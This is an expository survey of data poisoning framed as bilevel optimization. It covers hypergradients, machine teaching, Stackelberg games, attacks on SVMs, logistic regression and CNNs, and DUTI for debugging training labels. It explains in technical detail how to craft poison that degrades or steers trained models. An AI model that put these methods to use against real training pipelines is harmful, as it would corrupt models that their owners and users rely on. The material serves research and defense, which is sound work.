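# Bilevel Optimization Formulations of Data Poisoning and Their Scalable Solvers

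## Poisoning written as an optimization over training

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker chooses some of the data, but someone else's training algorithm turns all the data into a model, so the attacker affects the model's behaviour only through training. To choose the data well, the attacker has to work out what training will do with it. This makes poisoning a bilevel optimization problem, which is an optimization problem that contains a second one, in this case training the model.

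Attackers can poison training data when it is collected from the web or from users. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes outsiders who leave corrupted data on the web for bots to harvest, and others who send it directly to a chatbot, a spam filter or a database of user profiles. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of PDFRate, an online malware detector that let users confirm or dispute its classifications. A malicious user could degrade the detector over time by submitting wrong feedback.

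In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) classify poisoning attacks by goal. Indiscriminate attacks lower accuracy on ordinary test data as a whole, targeted attacks cause errors on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor attacks plant a hidden pattern that triggers a chosen output. Indiscriminate attacks are the simplest case of the nested problem because the attacker tries to raise the same loss that the learner tries to lower.

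### Training, the gradient and the Hessian

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers, and training means searching for parameters that make the total loss on the training data as small as possible.

A very small regression problem shows all the parts. The model is y = θx, a line through the origin with slope θ, and there are two clean training points, (1, 1) and (2, 2). The loss on a point is one half of the squared error, and the losses add up to

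½(θ − 1)² + ½(2θ − 2)² = 2.5(θ − 1)².

The minimum lies at θ = 1, where the line passes through both points and the loss is zero.

The minimum is easy to read off when there is only one parameter, but with millions it is usually found by gradient descent. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so the algorithm subtracts a small multiple of it from the parameters and repeats. In the example, the gradient is 5(θ − 1). Starting from θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, θ goes to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, halving its distance from 1 each time. At the minimum, the gradient is zero and the updates stop.

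The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. In this example, it is the single number 5. It measures how sharply the loss curves at its minimum. The larger the Hessian, the less a new data point with a given gradient shifts that minimum. Most methods for computing poison need the Hessian or an approximation that takes less computation.

Linear regression and logistic regression, which predicts the probability that an input belongs to one of two classes, both have convex losses, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Training often includes a regularization term, a penalty on large parameters, and a squared penalty makes the minimum of a convex loss unique. Neural network losses generally have neither property, and in practice training stops before it reaches an exact minimum.

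### The nested problem

In the standard setting the poisoner can add points to the training set. The clean points already there, the training algorithm and the inputs the model will meet in use are all out of reach. Let D be the clean training set, with n points, P the poison, V a set of clean validation points that the attacker holds, and F the feasible set, the points that the attacker may use. The attacker's problem is then

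maximize L(V, θ\*(P)) over sets P of at most εn points from F,

subject to θ\*(P) ∈ arg min over θ of J(D ∪ P, θ).

Muñoz-González and colleagues use this same form, apart from notation, as do Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*.

The second line is the inner problem, the learner's own training. J is the training objective, which is the loss on clean and poisoned points together plus any regularization, and "arg min" denotes the parameters that minimize it. The formula uses ∈ because several parameter settings may tie for the minimum. When they do, the damage depends on which one the learner reaches, so Muñoz-González and colleagues evaluate the attack at the exact solution that training returns.

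The first line is the outer problem, where L is the trained model's loss on clean validation data only. If L included the poisoned points, a high value might only mean that the model fits those points badly, which harms nobody. L excludes regularization for a similar reason. As Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) point out in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, regularization is part of the defender's procedure, not part of the attacker's measure of success.

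Lu and colleagues measure the poison budget ε as a fraction of the clean training set, so ε = 0.03 with 50,000 clean images allows 1,500 poisoned ones. Other authors measure it as a fraction of the whole training set, including the poison, which gives a slightly smaller number for the same attack. The feasible set F contains valid inputs, such as images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. If the defender removes suspicious points before training (data sanitization), F shrinks to the points that would survive.

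Costa and colleagues give a complete example of the problem. The learner fits a logistic regression with a squared penalty on features scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker injects a fixed number of points with preset labels, choosing only their features to maximize the logistic loss on the clean training data, which therefore also serves as the validation set.

The regression example can do the same. Add one poisoned point (u, v) to the two clean ones and the learner minimizes 2.5(θ − 1)² + ½(uθ − v)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

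θ = (5 + uv)/(5 + u²),

and the outer loss on the clean points is 2.5(θ − 1)². Take u = 2 and v = −2, a point that flatly contradicts the clean point (2, 2). Then θ = (5 − 4)/(5 + 4) = 1/9, or about 0.11, and the outer loss rises from zero to about 1.98. The model now predicts 0.22 where the right answer is 2.

Training has worked correctly here, finding the θ that best fits all the points supplied. At θ = 1, the loss on the poisoned point alone would be ½ · 4² = 8, while θ = 0.11 brings the total training loss down to 4.44. Cinà and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the bilevel problem to the conflict between its two levels, since the inner problem minimizes a loss and the outer problem maximizes one, both on data from the same distribution.

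The formula for θ also shows which poisoned points have no effect. A point with v = u lies on the clean line, so it leaves θ at 1. A point with u = 0 also leaves θ at 1, whatever its v, because the slope has no effect on the prediction at zero. The formula also shows why the attacker's problem needs a feasible set. With u fixed at 2, the outer loss grows without limit as v decreases, so there is no best attack unless v is bounded. One poisoned point to two clean ones is a very large budget, ε = 0.5, and realistic attackers have to work with a few per cent.

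### The hypergradient

The outer loss 2.5(θ − 1)² does not contain u or v, so the poison affects it only by changing θ. The same is true of the general problem, because L(V, θ\*(P)) depends only on the clean validation points and the trained parameters.

Gradient descent-ascent, the obvious algorithm, therefore fails. It alternates between the attacker's gradient step on the poison to raise the outer loss and the learner's gradient step on θ to lower the training loss. As Lu and colleagues note, the derivative of the outer loss with respect to the poison is exactly zero when θ is held fixed, so the poison never changes. The attacker instead needs the hypergradient, the derivative that takes retraining into account. By the chain rule, it is the product of the derivative of the validation loss with respect to the trained parameters and the derivative of the trained parameters with respect to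 the poison.

In the small example, one can estimate the hypergradient with respect to v by changing v slightly and retraining. Lowering v from −2 to −2.1 reduces θ from 0.111 to 0.089 and raises the outer loss from 1.98 to 2.08. The hypergradient is therefore close to −1 (differentiating the formula gives −0.99), and the attacker should lower v. In a real attack, this method would require one retraining for every coordinate of every poisoned point at every step, and a single image of 28 × 28 pixels already has 784 coordinates. The first factor in the product is an ordinary gradient on the validation set, which takes little compute. The second factor, the response of training to its data, is the computationally demanding one. One can obtain it either from the conditions that hold at the end of training or by differentiating through the training run.

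Poison usually affects the outer loss only through the trained parameters, but a kernel support vector machine (SVM) can be an exception. An SVM classifier separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. Its kernel form, which allows curved boundaries, stores some of the training points and compares new inputs with them. Muñoz-González and colleagues observe that if a poisoned point is among those stored, the outer loss also depends on it directly. The hypergradient then has a second term, but the method is otherwise the same.

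### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

Adding points to the training set gives an attacker less power than changing existing ones, but it is usually more plausible. Lu and colleagues concentrate on adding points because changing existing ones would require breaking into the defender's database. They think the stronger power better fits a data owner who alters data before release so that nobody can train a useful model on it. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) instead replaces clean points with poisoned ones, and *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) lets the attacker shift the responses of real points, within a limit on the total shift, but not fabricate new points.

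Replacing a training point can do much more damage than adding one. In the running example, adding (2, −2) gave an outer loss of 1.98. If the same point replaces (2, 2), the learner trains only on (1, 1) and (2, −2), the slope falls to −0.6, and the loss on the two original points is 6.4. Replacement removes a clean point as well as adding a poisoned one, so the same budget does not represent the same attack strength in the two settings.

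Attackers also differ in whether they control the labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that change only labels, attacks that change only inputs, and attacks that change both or invent whole samples. An attacker poisoning a spam filter, for example, chooses the text of the messages, but the recipients decide whether to mark them as spam. Most bilevel attacks fix the label beforehand and optimize only the input, which in the regression example would mean fixing v and searching over u.

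The formula also assumes that the attacker can write down the inner problem. Muñoz-González and colleagues define a perfect-knowledge attacker as one who has the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and its trained parameters. They defend this unrealistic assumption as a worst case that shows how much damage poisoning could do. An attacker with limited knowledge solves the same bilevel problem using surrogates, either similar data from another source or a different learning algorithm, and hopes that the poison also works on the real learner. Lu and colleagues assume an attacker between these two, who knows the training data, the model and the training procedure but has no access to the test data.

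Muñoz-González and colleagues tested whether poison made against one model also harms others, using spam and ransomware detection with 100 training samples and up to 20 poisoned points. Poison made against one linear classifier worked about as well against another, and had a smaller but noticeable effect on a neural network with ten hidden units. Poison made against the network had much less effect on the linear models. These models are tiny, so the results are limited evidence of how poison transfers between large networks.

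### Error rate and loss

An attacker targeting a classifier wants to raise its error rate, the share of inputs it gets wrong. The error rate is a poor objective for gradient methods because moving a poisoned point slightly shifts the decision boundary only slightly. Usually no validation point crosses the boundary, so the error rate doesn't change and its derivative is zero. Attackers therefore maximize a smoother loss. For SVMs they usually choose the hinge loss, which is zero for a point on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin, and grows linearly as the point moves from the margin towards the wrong side and beyond. Muñoz-González and colleagues use the log-loss, which penalizes a low predicted probability for the correct class.

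Using validation loss as a substitute for the error rate can mislead. A single validation point very far on the wrong side of the decision boundary adds a great deal to the loss but only one error to the count, so an attack might raise the loss while hardly changing the error rate. On small synthetic problems, where both can be computed over a whole grid of attack points, Muñoz-González and colleagues found the log-loss a good approximation to the error. The attacker also tunes the poison to the validation set, so error on a separate test set is a more reliable measure of the attack's effect.

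### The attack of 2012

Cinà and colleagues credit *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) with pioneering the gradient-based attack that the bilevel formula describes, though earlier researchers had poisoned simple anomaly detectors. The attack copies a training point from the class under attack and flips its label. It then uses the conditions that an optimal SVM satisfies to compute the gradient of the validation hinge loss with respect to that point, moves the point a small step, and updates the SVM. It repeats these steps until the loss stops rising. For some kernels, including the linear one, the loss has no upper limit, much as with v above, so the authors had to bound how far the point could move.

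"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" tests the attack on a linear SVM that classifies pairs of MNIST handwritten digits (7 vs. 1, 9 vs. 8 and 4 vs. 0), with 100 training images and 500 validation images. In the runs shown, adding one image to the training set raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Much of this increase came from the optimization, since the error had risen much less at the first iteration, when the image was only mislabelled. The optimization also changed the images visibly. For example, the bottom of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1.

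That is a large effect for one point in a hundred, but a linear classifier trained on only 100 images of 784 pixels each is unusually easy to manipulate. When the authors repeated the experiment with more points and random samples, the error varied considerably between runs. They acknowledge that their attacker must know the training data, control the label of the added point, and be able to turn the optimized features back into a real object. This last step is trivial for an image but much harder for an email or a program. A follow-up, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), adds the assumption that the attacker does not alter test data, and it identifies classifiers that are repeatedly retrained on data gathered in use as natural targets.

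### Families of solver

Later work has mostly kept the formulation and changed how it is solved. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) divides general bilevel solvers into three families, and poisoning attacks use all three to some degree.

Implicit methods, including the 2012 attack, use the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero at the trained parameters and must remain zero as the poison changes. The hypergradient can then be computed by solving a linear system in the Hessian. For a model with p parameters, solving this system directly takes time proportional to p³ and memory proportional to p², so large models need approximations. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, which neural network training seldom does.

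Unrolling treats training as a finite sequence of update steps and differentiates through them, so training does not have to reach an exact minimum. The method requires the intermediate parameters, which take a lot of memory to store in long runs, and cutting the run short biases the gradient. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid storing these parameters by running gradient descent backwards and recomputing them at each step, which let them poison a small convolutional network directly.

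Value-function methods replace the inner problem with a constraint that the training loss at θ may not exceed the lowest training loss attainable on the same data. These methods need only first derivatives, but they add variables and constraints, and Liao and colleagues consider it less clear how well the approach scales.

Other attacks avoid solving the full bilevel problem. One simplification gives attacker and learner the same loss on the same mixed data, which turns the two levels into a single max-min problem. Another picks a target model with bad parameters in advance and looks for data that leads training to it. Gradient matching freezes the network and searches for poison whose training gradient moves the parameters in the direction the attacker wants. Goldblum and colleagues also describe attacks that train a second network to generate poison, so that each further point takes almost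 no computation. All of these methods need less computation than the original problem, but none shows how much damage a better attack within the same budget could have done.

Costa and colleagues apply global optimization to the logistic-regression attack. They rewrite the attack as a single problem with bounds on every variable in its nonconvex constraints, then pass it to SCIP, a general-purpose solver that searches for the best solution while computing an upper bound on what any solution could achieve. On eight datasets, the reformulation substantially lowered this upper bound within a fixed time limit, but proving that an attack was the best possible remained difficult, even for a model as simple as logistic regression.

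## Machine teaching: designing a training set for a chosen outcome

Machine learning takes a training set and finds a model. In machine teaching, a teacher who already has a model in mind and knows the learner's algorithm looks for the best training set that will produce that model. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, presents this as an inverse problem to machine learning, with education as its main use. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, give the example of a geologist who knows how to classify rocks but can teach students only by choosing samples to show them. A poisoning attacker likewise knows what model they want but can produce it only through the data.

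In the regression example, suppose the attacker wants a slope of 0, so that the model predicts 0 for every input. With one added point (u, v), the trained slope is (5 + uv)/(5 + u²), which is zero whenever uv = −5. Adding any one of the points (1, −5), (2, −2.5) or (5, −1) therefore produces the same model. To choose between training sets with the same result, the attacker needs some measure of the effort each one requires.

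### Teaching dimension

The simplest measure of teaching effort is the number of examples. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, count the fewest labelled examples needed to rule out every classifier in a given class except the target. The teaching dimension of the class is this number for the classifier that needs the most examples. Their teacher knows that the learner will pick some classifier consistent with the examples, but not which algorithm it uses. This prevents collusion, such as an agreement that showing the fifth input means "choose the fifth classifier".

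*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) illustrates the definition with thresholds on the integers from 1 to 10. A classifier with threshold θ labels every integer below θ as −1 and the rest as +1, and θ can be anything from 1 to 11. To teach θ = 9, the teacher shows 8 with the label −1 and 9 with the label +1, and no other threshold fits both. Every threshold from 2 to 10 takes two examples, while 1 and 11 take one each.

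On a continuous line, no finite set of examples singles out one threshold, because there is always a gap between the last −1 and the first +1. However, an SVM puts its boundary midway between the two nearest opposite examples, so a teacher who knows that the learner is an SVM can teach any threshold exactly with two oppositely labelled points placed symmetrically around it. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, locating a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 random examples, about 10 if the learner can choose which points to have labelled, and two if a teacher chooses them.

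Chosen examples can therefore teach far more than the same number of random ones, though not in every class of classifiers. Goldman and Kearns describe a class with one classifier that labels every input positive and, for each input, another that labels only that input negative. To teach the first classifier, the teacher has to show every input, because each example rules out only one of the others.

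A poisoner usually also has to overcome the clean data. Regularization is a similar obstacle in Liu and Zhu's results for learners that minimize a regularized loss. Teaching exact parameters θ\* to an SVM without an intercept requires ⌈μ‖θ\*‖²⌉ examples, where μ is the regularization weight. Ridge regression (linear regression with a squared penalty) needs only one example if it has no intercept, but the penalty shrinks the slope towards zero, so the teacher has to place the example beyond the target line.

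The clean points in the regression example act like a penalty that pulls the slope towards 1. To teach a slope θ\* with one added point at u, the attacker must set

v = θ\*u + 5(θ\* − 1)/u.

The first term puts the point on the target line, and the second moves it past the line. The 5 is the Hessian of the clean loss, so more clean data requires a larger overshoot or more poisoned points.

### The attacker's risk and effort

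Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, apply machine teaching to an attacker who starts from an existing training set D₀ and changes it into D. The attacker's problem is

minimize R(θ) + E(D, D₀) over the data sets D that the attacker can produce,

subject to θ ∈ arg min over θ′ of J(D, θ′).

R is the attacker's risk, which is low when the trained model suits the attacker. In most of their examples, it is half the squared distance between the trained parameters and a target model. E, the effort, measures how much the attacker has changed the data. Zhu's *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* had already balanced a learner's future loss against a teacher's effort in this way.

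The risk R can also be defined without a target model. If R is the negative of the validation loss, and E is zero within the poison budget and infinite beyond it, the problem becomes the indiscriminate attack defined earlier. Choosing a target first makes the problem easier to work with, but it doesn't determine which target would do the most damage.

For a convex learner, Mei and Zhu reduce the two levels to one by replacing the inner problem with its optimality conditions. If training has no constraints, the condition is ∇J(D, θ) = 0, which holds exactly when θ minimizes the training loss J. If training has constraints, as in the usual form of the SVM, the full KKT conditions are needed. The attacker then minimizes over D and θ together, subject to these conditions.

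Suppose that in the regression example the attacker may change only the responses of the two clean points, by δ₁ and δ₂. The training condition becomes

5θ = 5 + δ₁ + 2δ₂,

and a slope of 0 requires δ₁ + 2δ₂ = −5. If effort is the sum of squared changes, the cheapest solution is δ = (−1, −2), which moves both points onto the line y = 0. If effort is the sum of absolute changes, the cheapest solution leaves the first point alone and lowers the second by 2.5, because a change at x = 2 moves the slope twice as far as the same change at x = 1.

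Most learners do not allow such a direct solution. Mei and Zhu's general procedure alternates gradient steps with retraining, like the 2012 SVM attack, but it can change many points at once. The gradient steps require data that can vary continuously, so the procedure can change features and regression responses but not class labels. *Manipulating Predictions over Discrete Inputs in Machine Teaching* (2024) notes that the KKT approach fails with discrete inputs and that the problem is generally NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (2015), Mei and Zhu recast some NP-hard attacks as problems for which greedy search has guarantees.

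### Attacks on three learners

The SVM experiment used 1,600 wines with 11 measured features and a label for good or poor quality. The attacker could change any feature of any wine but no labels, and wanted alcohol to look like the only feature related to quality. As the target model, Mei and Zhu trained a second SVM on labels that depended only on alcohol content. Their attack reduced the risk to zero with an effort of 370, mostly by changing the alcohol values. A simpler attack, which moved each wine to the nearest point that the target model classified with zero hinge loss, needed an effort of 515.

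The logistic regression experiment used Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails described by 57 features, most of them word frequencies. The attacker wanted the spam filter to ignore the word "credit", so the target came from a model trained with that word's frequency set to zero in every email. Using that altered data set as the poison would reach the target with an effort of 390, while the optimized attack needed only 232. The optimized attack lowered the frequency of "credit" in spam and raised it in legitimate email until the word no longer helped to tell them apart.

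The linear regression experiment used the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. Ordinary regression gave a slope of about −0.1 days per year, a warming trend. The attacker's goal was to hide this trend by changing the yearly figures. With squared effort, the best attack changed every year's figure, tilting the series until it was flat. With absolute effort, it changed only the last year's figure, by a large amount.

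If the slope is exactly −0.1, the regression formula implies that the first attack changes no year by more than 5 days, while the second adds about 172 frozen days to a single year. The second still requires less absolute effort, because the small changes in the first add up to 255 days. But anyone looking at a plot of the data would notice the altered year.

These experiments show that the method can steer three simple learners to a chosen model. They are weaker evidence of what a real attacker could do, because the attacker in them could alter every record and, in the wine and email attacks, change any feature by any amount. Mei and Zhu describe the attack goals as fictitious, and none of the three goals is to lower overall accuracy.

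### Effort compared with a fixed budget

A fixed budget limits how much the attacker may change, and the attacker normally uses all of it. With an effort term, the attacker stops when the reduction in risk from further change no longer outweighs the added effort. In the regression example with a target slope of 0, risk ½θ² and effort (λ/2)(δ₁² + δ₂²), the best attack leaves the slope at 5λ/(1 + 5λ), which is 1/3 for λ = 0.1 and 5/6 for λ = 1. A smooth penalty like this always makes the attacker stop short of the target, so the zero risks in the SVM and logistic regression experiments must be approximate.

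The effort term also distinguishes between attacks that change the same number of points. A budget of 101 altered records would allow both lake attacks without showing which is less conspicuous. A budget can also limit the size of changes, as in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, which caps the total change to the responses. The two approaches then overlap, because any data set that minimizes risk plus effort also minimizes risk among the data sets that take no more effort. Zhu and colleagues give a third version, which minimizes effort subject to a limit on the risk. This version is the most useful for finding how much of the data an attacker would have to change to produce a particular model.

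Choosing the measure and its weight is difficult. Changes in parameters and changes in data have no common unit, so λ is somewhat arbitrary. Mei and Zhu used 0.1 for the SVM and 0.01 for logistic regression, so we cannot tell from the efforts of 370 and 232 which learner is easier to attack. A small norm also does not guarantee that an attack is hard to detect, as the 172-day change shows.

### What "optimal" means

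Mei and Zhu call an attack optimal if it has the lowest sum of risk and effort among all the data sets the attacker could produce. In the lake experiment, they found the optimal attack exactly. The trained slope is a linear function of the yearly figures, so the problem is convex and has a closed-form solution for each measure of effort. They also state that their SVM attack problem is convex, but leave the proof to a longer version of the paper.

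The logistic regression attack has no such guarantee, and Costa and colleagues point out that Mei and Zhu did not certify it as globally optimal. Its training condition contains the curved logistic function and products of features and weights, so the set of solutions is not convex. Gradient descent can stop at a data set that no small change improves, even when a very different one would be better. The effort of 232 is therefore an upper limit on what an attacker needs to get that close to the target, and an attacker limited to 200 might still succeed. Beating the baseline of 390 is only modest evidence that the search came near the optimum, since the baseline removes "credit" from every email without trying to save effort.

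### When the attacker does not know the learner

Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker knows everything about the learning algorithm, including the regularization weight. They call this a strong assumption, and a real attacker will rarely have that knowledge. Even a small mistake about the weight can make the learner miss the intended result. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a teacher who thinks that a ridge regression has a penalty weight of 1 can teach it a slope of 1 with the single point (1, 2). If the weight is actually 2, the learner arrives at a slope of 2/3.

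One reply is the worst-case argument, described earlier, for assuming that the attacker has full knowledge. This argument gives an upper limit on the damage only if someone has found the best attack. If the solver returned a local optimum, a less informed attacker using a better search could do more damage. The reply is therefore convincing for the lake regression, but much less so for models whose attacks nobody can solve exactly.

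The attacker can also optimize against a surrogate model. Transfer tests by Muñoz-González and colleagues support this approach for similar linear classifiers, though only on small data sets. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy for choosing actions from the rewards they bring. The attacker lowers a surrogate policy's return, and the objective again includes an effort term, here a weighted penalty for departing from the true environment.

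Zhu and colleagues describe several ways to depend less on a single guess about the learner. The teacher can choose the data set with the best worst-case or average result over a range of possible learners, although one data set generally cannot teach all of them perfectly. A teacher who can query the learner can use its predictions to estimate the unknown regularization weight. A teacher who knows nothing about the algorithm can still try data sets and observe the outcome, but each trial requires a full training run. A poisoner can seldom use Goldman and Kearns's approach of teaching every consistent learner at once, because usually no model fits both the poison and the clean data.

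### Finding errors in a training set

The same optimization can repair data. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) starts with a few items that an expert has verified and a training set that may contain wrong labels. Its method, DUTI, looks for the smallest change to the training labels that would make the trained model predict the trusted items correctly. An expert then checks the labels that DUTI would change.

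DUTI also requires the new model to agree with the corrected training labels. Without this requirement, the smallest change that fits the trusted items can alter a correct label and leave a wrong one. In the regression example, suppose that the training points are (1, −1) and (2, 2), where the first label is wrong, and that (3, 3) is a trusted item. The trained slope is 0.6 and has to rise to 1 to fit the trusted item. The smallest total label change that achieves this raises the second label from 2 to 3 and leaves the first at −1. But a line with slope 1 passes through neither (1, −1) nor (2, 3), so requiring agreement rules out this change and forces the labels to be 1 and 2, which corrects the wrong label.

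DUTI relaxes these requirements into losses, adds a penalty on label changes and replaces the training problem with its KKT condition, much as Mei and Zhu do. It starts with a penalty just low enough to allow some change, then halves it repeatedly until it has flagged more labels than the expert is willing to check. Labels flagged earlier rank as more suspicious. For kernel ridge regression, the problem is convex, so the solver can find the global optimum.

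Zhang and colleagues compared DUTI with influence functions, which estimate the effect of each label on the trusted items, and with a rule that copies the label of the nearest trusted item. In one regression test, they took 100 points from a noisy sine curve and flipped the 24 that formed one peak. Given three trusted points on one side of the peak, DUTI flagged errors across all of it, while the other two methods missed about half. On 400 digit images with 133 wrong labels and 160 trusted items, DUTI corrected more than half of the errors in fewer than 200 attempts. Influence functions were almost as good at finding the wrong labels but worse at correcting them.

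DUTI also ranked errors better than the alternatives on loan data with 96 supposed errors and income data with 218. These errors had to be simulated, however. In the loan test, a label counted as wrong if it differed from the prediction of a classifier trained on 620 older applicants, and the same classifier supplied the trusted labels. The test therefore measures how well DUTI recovers that classifier's predictions, which may not be the right lending decisions.

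A wrong prediction on a trusted item can have causes other than wrong training labels. Zhang and colleagues note that the model may be too simple to fit the true pattern, it may have overfitted noisy data, or the trusted item may lie far from the training data. In those cases DUTI can flag correct labels, so the expert still needs to check the flagged items.

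## Attacker and learner as leader and follower

A Stackelberg game has two players, a leader and a follower. The leader commits to a move, anticipating the follower's reply, and the follower sees the move and chooses the best reply. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described competing firms this way in 1934. In poisoning, the attacker leads by committing to the data P and the learner follows by training, so the bilevel problem is the leader's problem. The best P, together with the parameters θ\*(P) that training returns for it, is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

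Machine teaching treats the learner as a known mechanism. Treating the learner as a follower in a game raises further questions, such as what happens when it has several equally good responses or can adjust more than the model parameters.

### Who moves first

In the regression example, with u fixed at 2 and v between −2 and 2, an attacker who leads chooses v = −2, which gives the outer loss of 1.98 found earlier.

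If both players moved at the same time, the natural solution would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves that neither player can improve on alone. The outer loss 2.5(θ − 1)² does not contain v, so at any given θ the attacker has no reason to prefer one v to another. Every v, paired with the slope that training returns for it, is therefore a Nash equilibrium, including v = 2, which lies on the clean line and does no damage.

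This is also why gradient descent-ascent fails. Starting from v = 1, the learner's steps bring θ to 7/9 and the outer loss to 0.12, but v never moves. The hypergradient at that point is about −0.25 and would push v down towards −2. Total gradient descent ascent, which Lu and colleagues use on neural networks, follows the hypergradient.

Early work used both Nash and Stackelberg games. According to Lu and colleagues, Dalvi and colleagues (2004) relied on Nash equilibrium, although their implementation had the attacker respond to a fixed surrogate model. Liu and Chawla (2009) used a Stackelberg game in which the adversary perturbs the whole training set, and searched for a solution with a genetic algorithm.

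The learner can also lead. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) studies an email provider who commits to a spam filter while spammers adapt their messages to it. The spammers change the data the trained model is applied to, so the game describes evasion rather than poisoning. A learner who fixed every parameter before the poison arrived would be immune to it, but could not learn from the new data. More realistically, the learner commits to part of the procedure, such as a filter or a regularization weight. Lu and colleagues consider both orders realistic, depending on whether the defender is aware of poisoning, and report that the order affects the results significantly.

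### Zero-sum and general-sum versions

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes poisoning as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, since the attacker wants a high test error and the defender a low one. But the learner cannot minimize test error directly, so it minimizes training loss instead. The game defined by the outer and inner losses is therefore general-sum, meaning that the two players' losses need not mirror each other. For example, the poisoned point (0, −5) raises the learner's training loss from zero to 12.5 but gains the attacker nothing, because a point at u = 0 leaves the slope at 1.

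The min-max relaxation makes the game zero-sum by using the training loss on the mixed data as both players' objective. The attacker's gradient at fixed θ is then no longer zero, but the relaxation also changes which poison the attacker prefers. An attacker who maximizes training loss picks the harmless point (0, −5) over (2, −2), because (2, −2) raises the training loss to only 4.44.

### When training has several minimizers

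Ties in training can change which poison is best. To see this, give the regression model a second feature z, so that it predicts θ₁x + θ₂z, and restrict both parameters to the range from −3 to 3. The clean training points are the same as before with z = 0, so they set θ₁ to 1 and contain no information about θ₂. The validation set has these two points and a third, at x = 0 and z = 1, whose correct answer is 0. The outer loss is then

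2.5(θ₁ − 1)² + ½θ₂².

Suppose the attacker can add one of two points. Point A is the earlier poison, with x = 2, z = 0 and the answer −2. It lowers θ₁ to 1/9 but leaves θ₂ undetermined, so the outer loss could be anything from 1.98 (at θ₂ = 0) to 6.48 (at θ₂ = ±3). Point B has x = 0, z = 1 and the answer −3. It leaves θ₁ at 1 and sets θ₂ to −3, so the outer loss is guaranteed to be 4.5.

The optimistic version of a bilevel problem lets the leader pick among the follower's tied replies. Point A is then worth 6.48, and the attacker chooses it. The pessimistic version assumes the follower gives the tied reply that is worst for the leader. A is then worth only 1.98, so the attacker chooses B. In real training, the gradient with respect to θ₂ is zero on A and the clean points, so gradient descent leaves θ₂ at its initial value, whether or not that value helps the attacker.

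A ridge penalty of (λ/2)(θ₁² + θ₂²) removes the tie by giving each training set a single minimizer, so the optimistic and pessimistic versions agree. With λ = 0.1, training on A gives θ₂ = 0 and an outer loss of 1.98, while training on B gives θ₂ = −2.73 and an outer loss of 3.72, so the attacker should choose B.

### Retraining a deep network

A ridge penalty does not guarantee a unique solution for deep networks, because their losses are not convex. Training can reach many different parameter settings with similarly low training loss, and the one it reaches depends on the random seed, the training algorithm and the architecture. Poison optimized against one trained network may therefore work much less well on another.

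He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, respond with what amounts to a pessimistic version of the problem. They consider every model whose loss on the poisoned training set is at most some threshold τ, and look for poison that works as well as possible on the model where it works worst. Since nobody can search that whole set, their method (SAPA) trains one network and shifts its parameters a short distance in the direction that weakens the attack fastest. If Q is the attacker's objective, written so that lower is better for the attacker, the shift is

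ρ∇Q/‖∇Q‖, with ρ = 0.05.

The attacker then updates the poison against the shifted network. The idea comes from sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to have low loss both at its own parameters and at nearby ones.

To attack overall accuracy, He and colleagues added SAPA to Error-Min, an existing attack that perturbs training images to make them easy to fit, so that the network learns the perturbations instead of the pictures. They limited each perturbation to 8/255 of the pixel range, computed the perturbations on a ResNet18 network, and then retrained ResNet18 from scratch five times. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, training on clean data gave 94.8% accuracy.

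| Share of images perturbed | Error-Min | Error-Min with SAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.2% | 10.9% |
| 80% | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 90.0% |

SAPA lowers accuracy almost to chance when the attacker perturbs every training image, but by less than five points when the attacker perturbs only half of them. These results therefore offer little evidence that indiscriminate attacks work with a budget of a few per cent. SAPA's small-budget results come from attacks with narrower goals. In one, the attacker perturbed 1% of the training images to make the network misclassify one chosen test image. Adding SAPA to gradient matching raised the success rate from 35.4% to 48.4%, again with perturbations of at most 8/255.

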